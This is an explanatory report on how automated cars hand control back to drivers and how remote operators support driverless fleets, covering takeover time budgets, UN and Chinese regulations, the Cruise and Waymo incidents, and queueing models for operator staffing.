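Drivers who had only been monitoring the car rated the episode as more mentally demanding than those who had been doing the memory task, and their skin showed more signs of arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare event is itself tiring, while a task gives drivers something to focus on. That is plausible, but drivers may also have neglected the memory task to watch the road. Judging by the labels in the brain-imaging analysis, the pedestrian seems to have come before the crashed car, so practice may explain part of the difference between the two hazards.

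### How much notice to give

A time budget has to cover the takeover time and whatever the driver does next. Liang and colleagues call the second part the takeover buffer:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}.$$

Experimenters have most often used a time budget of seven seconds. The studies in the review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Subtracting each study's typical takeover time from the budget it recommends leaves an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, so drivers seem to need more time after their first input than before it.

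That average is uncertain. Eight of the eleven listed studies recommended the longest budget they had tested, or the only one, so testing longer budgets might have produced longer recommendations. One study, which tested up to 15 seconds and recommended 15, also raises the average; without it, the average buffer would be 5.3 seconds.

A budget based on average takeover times fails many drivers. For example, suppose takeover times in dense traffic average 3.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, close to measured values, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail. Suppose also that a driver needs at least four seconds after the first input, the minimum buffer in one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues review.

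| Time budget | No input before the limit | Less than four seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 1.2% of drivers | 62% |
| 10 s | 0.05% | 3.7% |
| 12 s | less than 0.01% | 0.4% |

With seven seconds' notice, nearly all drivers touch the controls in time, but most have too little time left to complete the takeover. If every driver with less than four seconds left failed, only the 12-second budget would meet the 2% limit from the earlier example. The gain from longer notice would be smaller than this calculation suggests because people react more slowly when they have more time. In Gold's experiment, two extra seconds of notice gave drivers only about 1.2 extra seconds after their first input.

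Longer notice also requires the car to identify problems from further away. At 120 km/h, it covers 233 metres in seven seconds and 400 metres in twelve. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit or planned roadworks, and warnings from other vehicles might do the same for a crash around a bend. If debris falls off a lorry just ahead, no sensor can give twelve seconds' notice, so the car has to respond by itself.

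### Adapting the time to the driver

A car could instead predict how long its driver will need to take back control in the current traffic, and add a buffer. Sensors that track surrounding traffic and detect hands on the wheel are well tested for this. Cabin cameras are promising but work less well in poor light or when their view is blocked, and heart-rate sensors pick up a lot of noise. The car can give a slow driver more time only if it foresees the problem early enough or is able to slow down.

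*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator study of the buffer by the same Delft researchers. Fifty-seven drivers aged 18 to 72 each took back control nine times, always at 100 km/h with seven seconds to avoid a collision. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the difficulty of a memory task also varied. Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

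Drivers did best when they had five to six seconds left after their first input. Liang and colleagues conclude that longer buffers add little, but their experiment can't show this because it didn't test what happens when the car gives the same driver more time. The time budget was always seven seconds, so a driver had six seconds left only by responding within one. The comparison is therefore between fast and slow responders, and the fast ones may have been more skilled or faced easier situations.

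The researchers also asked drivers how much time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted a longer budget. The resulting rule sets the budget by adding 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, this gives a driver expected to take 3.1 seconds less time in total (8.4 seconds) than one expected to take 2.9 (9.25 seconds).

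These budgets matched drivers' stated wishes better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. This is a weak test, because the researchers derived the buffers from the same drivers' answers. Also, since these drivers mostly wanted more time, a fixed eight or nine seconds might have done about as well. No driver has yet tried the adaptive rule.

A safer version would plan for slow responses as well as average ones. If a car predicts 3.5 seconds and that is the correct average, roughly half its drivers will still take longer. The car could instead start from the time within which, say, 99% of similar drivers respond (7.2 seconds in the example above) and add the buffer to that. The budget would then exceed 11 seconds, so the car could give drivers that much time only for problems it can foresee.

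### Can a warning come too early?

Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as drivers get more notice, level off, and then become somewhat worse. They drew this curve from a reading of the literature and did not fit it to data.

The main worry about long notice is that an early request looks like a false alarm. The driver looks up, sees an open road and goes back to the film, and may then ignore the next request as well. The review cites Huang and Pitts (2022) for this, but their experiment tested only four and seven seconds, and seven worked better. Some evidence from longer intervals does support the worry. In a study of two-stage warnings, drivers paid more attention to their side task when the stages were nine seconds apart than when they were seven seconds apart. Another study tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and concluded that ten was acceptable, with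 little safety gain beyond that. But elderly drivers in a third study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Overall, the case against long notice is much weaker than the case against very short notice.

A two-stage warning is meant to avoid the problem by using the first message to prepare the driver and the second as the command to take over. After the first, the driver can put down the tablet and look around without wondering why the road seems clear. An early message that includes the reason for the warning, such as roadworks in one kilometre, should also be harder to mistake for a fault.

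Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tested a smell as the early cue. Participants spent 20 minutes in a monotonous automated drive before a stationary vehicle appeared ahead. They heard an alert on its own, with a puff of peppermint released at the same moment, or with the peppermint released three seconds earlier. Average takeover times were 3.8, 3.2 and 2.1 seconds respectively. However, only two of the eight people in the early-scent condition recalled smelling anything, compared with eight of 13 when scent and sound came together. Technical faults also eliminated 21 of the 54 planned trials, and each type of reminder was tested in a different version of the scenario, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that one reminder works better.

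Drivers crashed in 16 of the 33 remaining trials, even though the average response time was under four seconds in every condition. They rated the combined sound and scent as the most effective reminder, but crashed in seven of the 13 trials that used it. A quick response and a driver's confidence in the warning are therefore not good substitutes for checking whether the car got past the obstacle.

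Early warnings also depend on what the car can predict. The further ahead it predicts, the more often it will warn about problems it could have handled, and each unnecessary warning gives the driver another reason to ignore the next one. Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid false alarms, but it used up nearly all the time that was left. An unnecessary preparatory message does less harm than an unnecessary handover, so the car can send the message before a handover is clearly needed. A driver who has fallen asleep may respond to neither the message nor the handover request, and the car then has to stop itself.

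## What must an automated car do when it reaches its limits?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies what a car must do, and within how many seconds, when its driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. It applies to Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on roads, mostly motorways, that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the limit is now 130 km/h.

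It uses the term "transition demand" instead of the usual "takeover request", and "minimum risk manoeuvre" instead of "minimal risk manoeuvre" for the manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop.

### Ten seconds, then the brakes

The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver. When one arises, it gives a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and cuts off any film or game on the car's built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include a vibration.

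If the driver still hasn't responded, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin ten seconds after the request at the earliest. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². If it holds a speed $v$ for a time $t$ and then brakes at a deceleration $a$, it covers a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop, about 524 metres in all.

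| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Steps up the warning | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to brake | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

This is more forgiving than Gold's simulator experiment, in which the car reached the crash site when the time budget ran out. Here the car starts to brake instead, and the driver can still take over during the nine seconds before it stops. A driver who responds slowly usually ends up stopped on a motorway, which is dangerous but much better than driving into a wreck.

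The exception is a severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply or brakes, when the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once. The regulation allows this but doesn't require it, and the manufacturer declares which failures will trigger it. The system may then be unable to meet the other requirements, and only has to aim for a safe transfer to the driver. So the driver may get the least notice when the car is least able to drive itself safely. Some of these failures, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure, also make the car harder to drive manually.

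### Planned and unplanned events

A motorway exit on the route is a planned event, because the car can identify it as soon as the driver switches the system on. The car must issue its takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. That means at least 524 metres before the exit at a steady 130 km/h, and about 201 metres at 60 km/h.

Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry are unplanned events. Drivers are very likely to meet them sooner or later, but the system can't predict when. Requesting a takeover at a fixed distance would make no sense, so the regulation requires the request as soon as the system detects the event. The car has to handle the situation in the meantime.

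Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead. It would reach the closure in 8.3 seconds, before it is allowed to begin the minimal risk manoeuvre. But the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, so the car can stop in time if it starts braking while it is still asking the driver to take over.

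Slowing down early also helps when there is no obstacle. If lane markings disappear, the car has to manage without them for at least ten seconds. If it slows at a gentle 2 m/s² from the moment of the request until it reaches 60 km/h, it needs about 296 metres to stop, compared with 524 if it doesn't slow early.

Some events leave no time for the driver to take over. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, using its full braking power if necessary or swerving if that is at least as safe. At 130 km/h, this applies to any stationary obstacle the car first detects less than about 130 metres ahead. Having the car respond by itself matches Bainbridge's advice for failures that develop within seconds.

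All of this depends on the system recognising that something is wrong. The manufacturer has to declare which types of situation lead to a request, but a car that mistakes roadworks for open road, as Waymo's may have done, will not make one. A regulation can require recognition, but engineers still have to work out how to achieve it, and approval tests can cover only a sample of the situations a car will meet.

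### Checking on the driver

The system must also monitor the driver throughout, because the driver has to be able to respond to a takeover request. It must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. To count as available, the driver must also have met at least two criteria in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberately moving the head or body, or using the controls. Otherwise the system gives a warning, and if the driver ignores it for 15 seconds, the system must request a takeover.

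Suppose a driver falls asleep just after meeting two of the criteria. In the slowest permitted case, 30 seconds pass before the system classes the driver as unavailable. The warning can last another 15 seconds and the request another ten, so the car might not start to brake for 55 seconds. At 130 km/h, it covers nearly two kilometres in that time. The delay is harmless as long as the car can drive itself, but if a severe failure happens before the car starts to brake, nobody is ready to take over.

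The criteria are also easy to meet, since a driver engrossed in a film still blinks and moves, and so counts as available. The check is stricter at the handover. If a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the system gives up control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for instance that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This should prevent some takeovers in which drivers take the wheel before they know what is happening. A driver who is holding the wheel can also override the system by steering or braking.

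Once the driver has control, the car may not automatically switch to another function that steers or controls the speed. Otherwise a driver might think the car was still driving itself when it had dropped to Level 2. The rule on screens has a gap, because the car can stop a film on its own display but not on a handheld tablet, and a handheld tablet delays a takeover more than the car's display does.

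### When stopping does harm

The way a car stops can injure someone. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at around 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

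In the recall it filed with NHTSA the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore directed the car to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

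Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, because other drivers may run into a car that stops in a traffic lane. It was disastrous here because the car did not detect that someone was underneath it. The same software that had misjudged the collision also chose where the car would stop. A minimal risk manoeuvre is therefore a weak safeguard against errors of perception unless the car has an independent way of detecting them. The penalty for a stop depends on the road, as in the earlier example with three options, and also on what has just happened to the car.

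Under UN Regulation No. 157, if a competent and careful driver would have noticed a collision, the system must respond as national traffic law requires, for example by stopping. This rule wouldn't have applied to a driverless car on a city street.

Even without a collision, it is often unclear where a car should stop. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates two meanings of "minimal risk condition", the state the car ends up in. The attainable condition is the best the system can reach, while the expected condition is the one it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, however limited the system is. If a car's software can't change lanes, the attainable condition may be a stop in a traffic lane when the expected one is a stop on the hard shoulder. A rule that requires only the attainable condition lets a manufacturer reduce its obligations by building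 a less capable system.

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a manoeuvre that reduces risk as much as the circumstances allow. At low speeds, a system that can't change lanes may stop in its own lane. Above 60 km/h, the system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It normally has to wait at least three seconds before changing lanes, and should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

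Someone also has to deal with the car once it has stopped. Shanghai rules that took effect in October 2026 require operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

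The two texts are parallel but have different legal effects. If it enters into force, UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global regulation has no direct effect. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, but can give notice that it won't.

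UN Regulation No. 157 assumes there is a driver in the seat, while the new rules also cover features that have no fallback user. If a feature does rely on a fallback user, that person must be inside the vehicle, so a remote operator doesn't qualify. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal definitions, says the fallback user must also be correctly seated, able to drive and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off.

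If nobody takes over, the car has to reach a "mitigated risk condition". Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a full stop with the parking brake on. The rules establish when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and the system's abilities. "Mitigated" is a better word than "minimal", since a car stopped in a traffic lane is still at considerable risk.

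In April 2026, SAE proposed guidance that would require features with and without a fallback user to aim for the same thing once the car has left its operational design domain, which is to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the working group had not fully explored how the two kinds of feature should differ. The group's experts recommended leaving one explanation out until the next phase of work.

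The notice given to the driver is also still under discussion. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council suggest that a car go straight to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover. The proposal would also suspend other activities as soon as the system starts to switch itself off. The first change fits well with the evidence on short notice, because a driver with two seconds to react may do worse than a car that simply brakes.

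The biggest change is in how manufacturers show that their systems are safe. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the rules put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and the monitoring of cars in service. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe within its operational design domain. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

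An inspector can check with a stopwatch whether a car waits ten seconds for the driver to take over. A safety case, which argues that handovers will be safe in fog, in dense traffic and with a tired driver, is much harder to judge but closer to what people want to know. A good one could address the slowest drivers and the rarest failures, which a single time limit doesn't cover, though a poor one could obscure them with too much documentation.

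Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent review a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation", because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. The organisation also wants incident reports to include whether the system had asked a person to intervene, whether it had begun a fallback stop, and how far such cars had driven. Without this information, nobody could work out how often handovers lead to crashes.

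The UN rules require manufacturers to report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed to. According to an SAE working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this category doesn't include cars that stop in an unsafe place or come into conflict with other road users on the way. A car that nearly hit a cyclist while pulling over could therefore count as having stopped successfully. The rules will probably change, since seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked in November 2026 for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029.

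### China's mandatory standard

China published a standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the ability to change lanes only above 60 km/h, so the Chinese standard is stricter for cars that drive themselves only in slow traffic.

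The fallback user must be able to intervene during the manoeuvre, and the system can't be used again until the driver restarts the vehicle. A Level 4 car has to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

Level 3 systems must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes three layers of checks in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Authorities review the company's ability to manage safety and audit its safety documents, and a third party then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. China combines the UN's safety case with more detailed requirements and outside testing.

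How strict this is will depend on the officials who apply it. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) found that the draft was full of words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", with few measurable limits. Most of those limits applied to Level 3, plausibly because a Level 3 rule has to cover the car, the driver and the transfer between them. The law firm found the focus on Level 3 counterintuitive, since Level 4 cars are more advanced.

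### The dispute over Level 3

Engineers and carmakers have argued for years about whether it is reasonable to let drivers stop paying attention and then ask them to take over at short notice.

Defenders of Level 3 point out that Level 2 depends on constant supervision, which people are bad at, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. Level 3 limits automation to conditions the car can handle, such as motorway traffic jams, and the car gives a clear request when the driver must take over. The law can then divide responsibility at the same point. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is engaged, with some exceptions, although the full scheme has not yet started. French law also relieves drivers of some responsibility, but they must still take over when asked.

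Some critics would rather have drivers keep watching the road. If the car misses traffic cones, it will not request a takeover, and a driver who is lawfully watching a film will not notice them either, though an attentive driver may. This argument is strongest for systems that have trouble recognising their own limits, but it depends on drivers continuing to watch.

Others would remove the need for a driver. Google gave up on a motorway system and concentrated on driverless cars after its employees tried the system out in 2013. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that some had napped, put on make-up or used their phones, and had lost the awareness they needed to take over. But Google had told these employees to keep watching the road, so their behaviour is at least as much evidence against Level 2 as against Level 3.

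The UN rules answer part of this objection, because a Level 3 car has to stop by itself if nobody responds. A fallback user is still useful even if the car always stops safely, because a driver who takes over can keep it from stopping on a motorway. If 99 out of 100 drivers respond in time, one car stops instead of 100. The rules do less about severe failures and situations that the car doesn't recognise. The case for Level 3 is therefore strongest on simple roads at low speeds, where both should be rarer and less harmful.

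Those limits also make the system less useful to customers. Mercedes-Benz won the first approval under UN Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, and BMW later offered a Level 3 system in its 7 Series. Both companies withdrew their systems in 2026. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in January that Mercedes-Benz was dropping its system from the revised S-Class because of limited demand and high costs. These commercial reasons are not evidence that drivers failed to take back control.

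China is still testing Level 3. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that the country gave two models conditional approval in 2025. One was a Changan model for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other was an Arcfox for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. In the national pilot scheme, a manufacturer applies together with an organisation that will use the cars. The first drivers may therefore have more training and supervision than private owners, which could make their takeovers look better.

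## What changes when one person helps many machines?

A Level 3 car has its own driver, but each person who helps a driverless fleet may serve dozens of vehicles. How soon a car gets help therefore depends on how many others need it at the same time.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, which the car in Austin used, the vehicle still does the driving. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network connection. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes driverless trucks that use only remote assistance. Aurora's staff can advise a truck on an unusual road closure, for example, but have no way to control its steering or brakes.

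Aurora was one of seven companies that US Senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026. All except Tesla replied that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Tesla wrote that an operator may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles an hour and never exceeding 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane, in which an agent prompts the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, but Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

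The table combines information from the companies' letters with delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way, not the time until a person answers.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | If no help comes or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Undisclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
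| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | No details |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Stops in a safe position |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Undisclosed | No details |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Looks for a place to pull over |
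| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | At worst 333 ms | Can pull over by itself |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and nearly 9 metres at 65. When a stationary car needs advice, a quarter-second delay matters much less than the wait for someone to become available. The companies say that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but the Waymo car in Austin acted on a wrong answer and passed the school bus.

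Waymo's cars request help from a human agent when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could confidently proceed. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question by itself before the agent replies. The agent then returns to a common pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent.

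Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. The reasons for these requests also change as the software improves. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. The fleet makes 500 requests an hour, which take 500 minutes of operator time, so about 8.3 operators are busy on average. Nine would be enough if requests arrived evenly, but they don't. If they arrive at random and handling times vary widely around one minute (an exponential distribution), cars wait more than a minute on average with nine operators and about three seconds with 12.

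Those 12 operators can handle 720 requests an hour. Suppose something makes every car request help ten times as often, so that 5,000 requests arrive per hour. After an hour, 4,280 would be unanswered, more than four times the number of cars. To keep the backlog from exceeding the number of cars, the example assumes that a waiting car makes no new requests.

If $D$ cars are still driving and each asks five times an hour, the queue stops growing when

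$$5D = 720, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = 144.$$

The other 856 cars are stationary. Operators are helping 12 of them, and the remaining 844 each wait about 70 minutes. Half the fleet would be stuck within about 11 minutes of the rise in requests.

A bigger fleet can make this worse. With 10,000 cars, about 94 operators rather than 120 would keep the share of delayed requests the same, because some cars need help when others don't. But a 13% rise in requests would overload those 94 operators, compared with 44% for the original 12. A company that staffs a growing fleet for ordinary days therefore ends up with proportionally less spare capacity for an emergency.

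### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

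Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The first traffic signals failed at around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. The cars were designed to wait for a reply, so some sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It didn't explain the timing of the surge, but the surge began around sunset, and darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret.

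Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the regulator's definition counts as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

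Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that only an expert review could determine whether each car needed help. It hasn't published how many cars were waiting for confirmation. The backlog held up some cars, but the records don't show what share of the stops it caused. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way.

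Emergency services also had to wait for people at Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from the city's emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended the service. Cars without passengers still had to get to a depot or parking place, and some of Waymo's facilities had lost power.

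Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His view fits the timeline, although the cars were designed to wait for a reply.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had added a system for prioritizing problems and increased training for hotline staff. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

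### Choosing which robot to help

When several robots need help at once, someone has to choose among them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score based on its current situation and its policy. Whenever a person is free, they go to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. People stay with a robot for a minimum time so they don't keep switching.

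The version that worked best gives human help first to robots that are stuck, then to robots that are uncertain what to do, and then to robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, though, the system leaves stuck robots idle. The policy is still poor, so people can do more good by steering other robots and giving the whole fleet new examples to learn from.

A simulation tested this with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, using trained programs as the supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. On all three, the fleet completed more tasks than it did under the other allocation rules. Its return on human effort, roughly successes per unit of supervisors' time, was up to 8.8 times as high. On the cube task, however, it needed more resets than under some of the other rules, perhaps because a robot that can't yet do the task drops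 the cube again after a restart.

The advantage was small when two people, working over the internet, helped four real robot arms push blocks. One likely reason is that people's arbitrary choices between equally good pushes made the robots seem uncertain.

Fleet-DAgger also assumes that the robots are independent and that a person can switch between them instantly with a full understanding of each situation. Neither assumption held in San Francisco. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. A score based only on each car's own situation leaves out how many others that car is blocking.

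### Working while a question waits

A machine can sometimes keep working after it asks for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models software agents that share one person who answers their questions. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, it can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. It can also submit a question, keep working or searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

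An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner. In one example, the person is available half the time and the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails. An agent with one unit of other work to do should ask at once, because the person may answer while it works. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but asking at once is still the best choice overall. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's time.

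The best order for answering questions depends on all the waiting tasks. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With just these two, the person should answer A first. If task C is also waiting, and its agent can't find the answer at all, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably withdraw its question and leave the person free for C. No score calculated for each task separately can give the right order in both cases.

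Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from pairs. If $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ with its own helper, and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ when they share one, the price of sharing is

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j.$$

Suppose two agents can only wait for the person, who is available half the time. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. At each step, the method adds up these penalties and chooses the plan with the lowest expected total.

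In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. It saved only 1.1% compared with a policy that ignored the price of sharing, but the saving grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks. In a test where language-model agents made purchasing decisions, the method saved 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. That test had only ten cases per setting, and the savings varied widely between them.

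Much like these agents, Waymo's cars usually settle a question before anyone replies. During the outage, some cars instead waited for confirmation at dark junctions. The model doesn't cover the danger of that wait to other road users, and it assumes that every answer is correct. It also treats the agents' searches as independent, so one agent's failure to find an answer doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

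### When every car asks at once

If a car's decision to ask for help accounts only for its own risk and the burden of a single request, it ignores the delay to other cars in the queue. This hardly matters on ordinary days, because if the 1,000 cars in the example ask independently, 20 or more requests arrive in the same minute only about once every 40 hours. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars running the same software meet junctions where the traffic lights are out, so many are likely to ask at the same time.

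Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive. The fleet in the example would need at least 84 operators to handle 5,000 requests an hour, and about 75 of them would normally have nothing to do. But requests with the same cause can often share an answer. For example, one person can mark a region as blacked out and so resolve many of the requests that hundreds of cars would otherwise send separately. A mistake would affect all those cars, so a shared answer needs more careful checking than advice to a single car.

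Cars also need a plan for when no one answers their request for help. One car can pull over as a minimal risk manoeuvre, but hundreds doing so at once would need the same kerb space and could block emergency routes. During the outage, Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to depots in waves.

A company can also take cars off the road before the queue gets long. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. A company has to act quickly, because in the example half the fleet was stuck within 11 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, though the two times aren't directly comparable because its cars could often proceed without an answer. An automatic limit on the number of active cars would react faster than a manager deciding to suspend the service.

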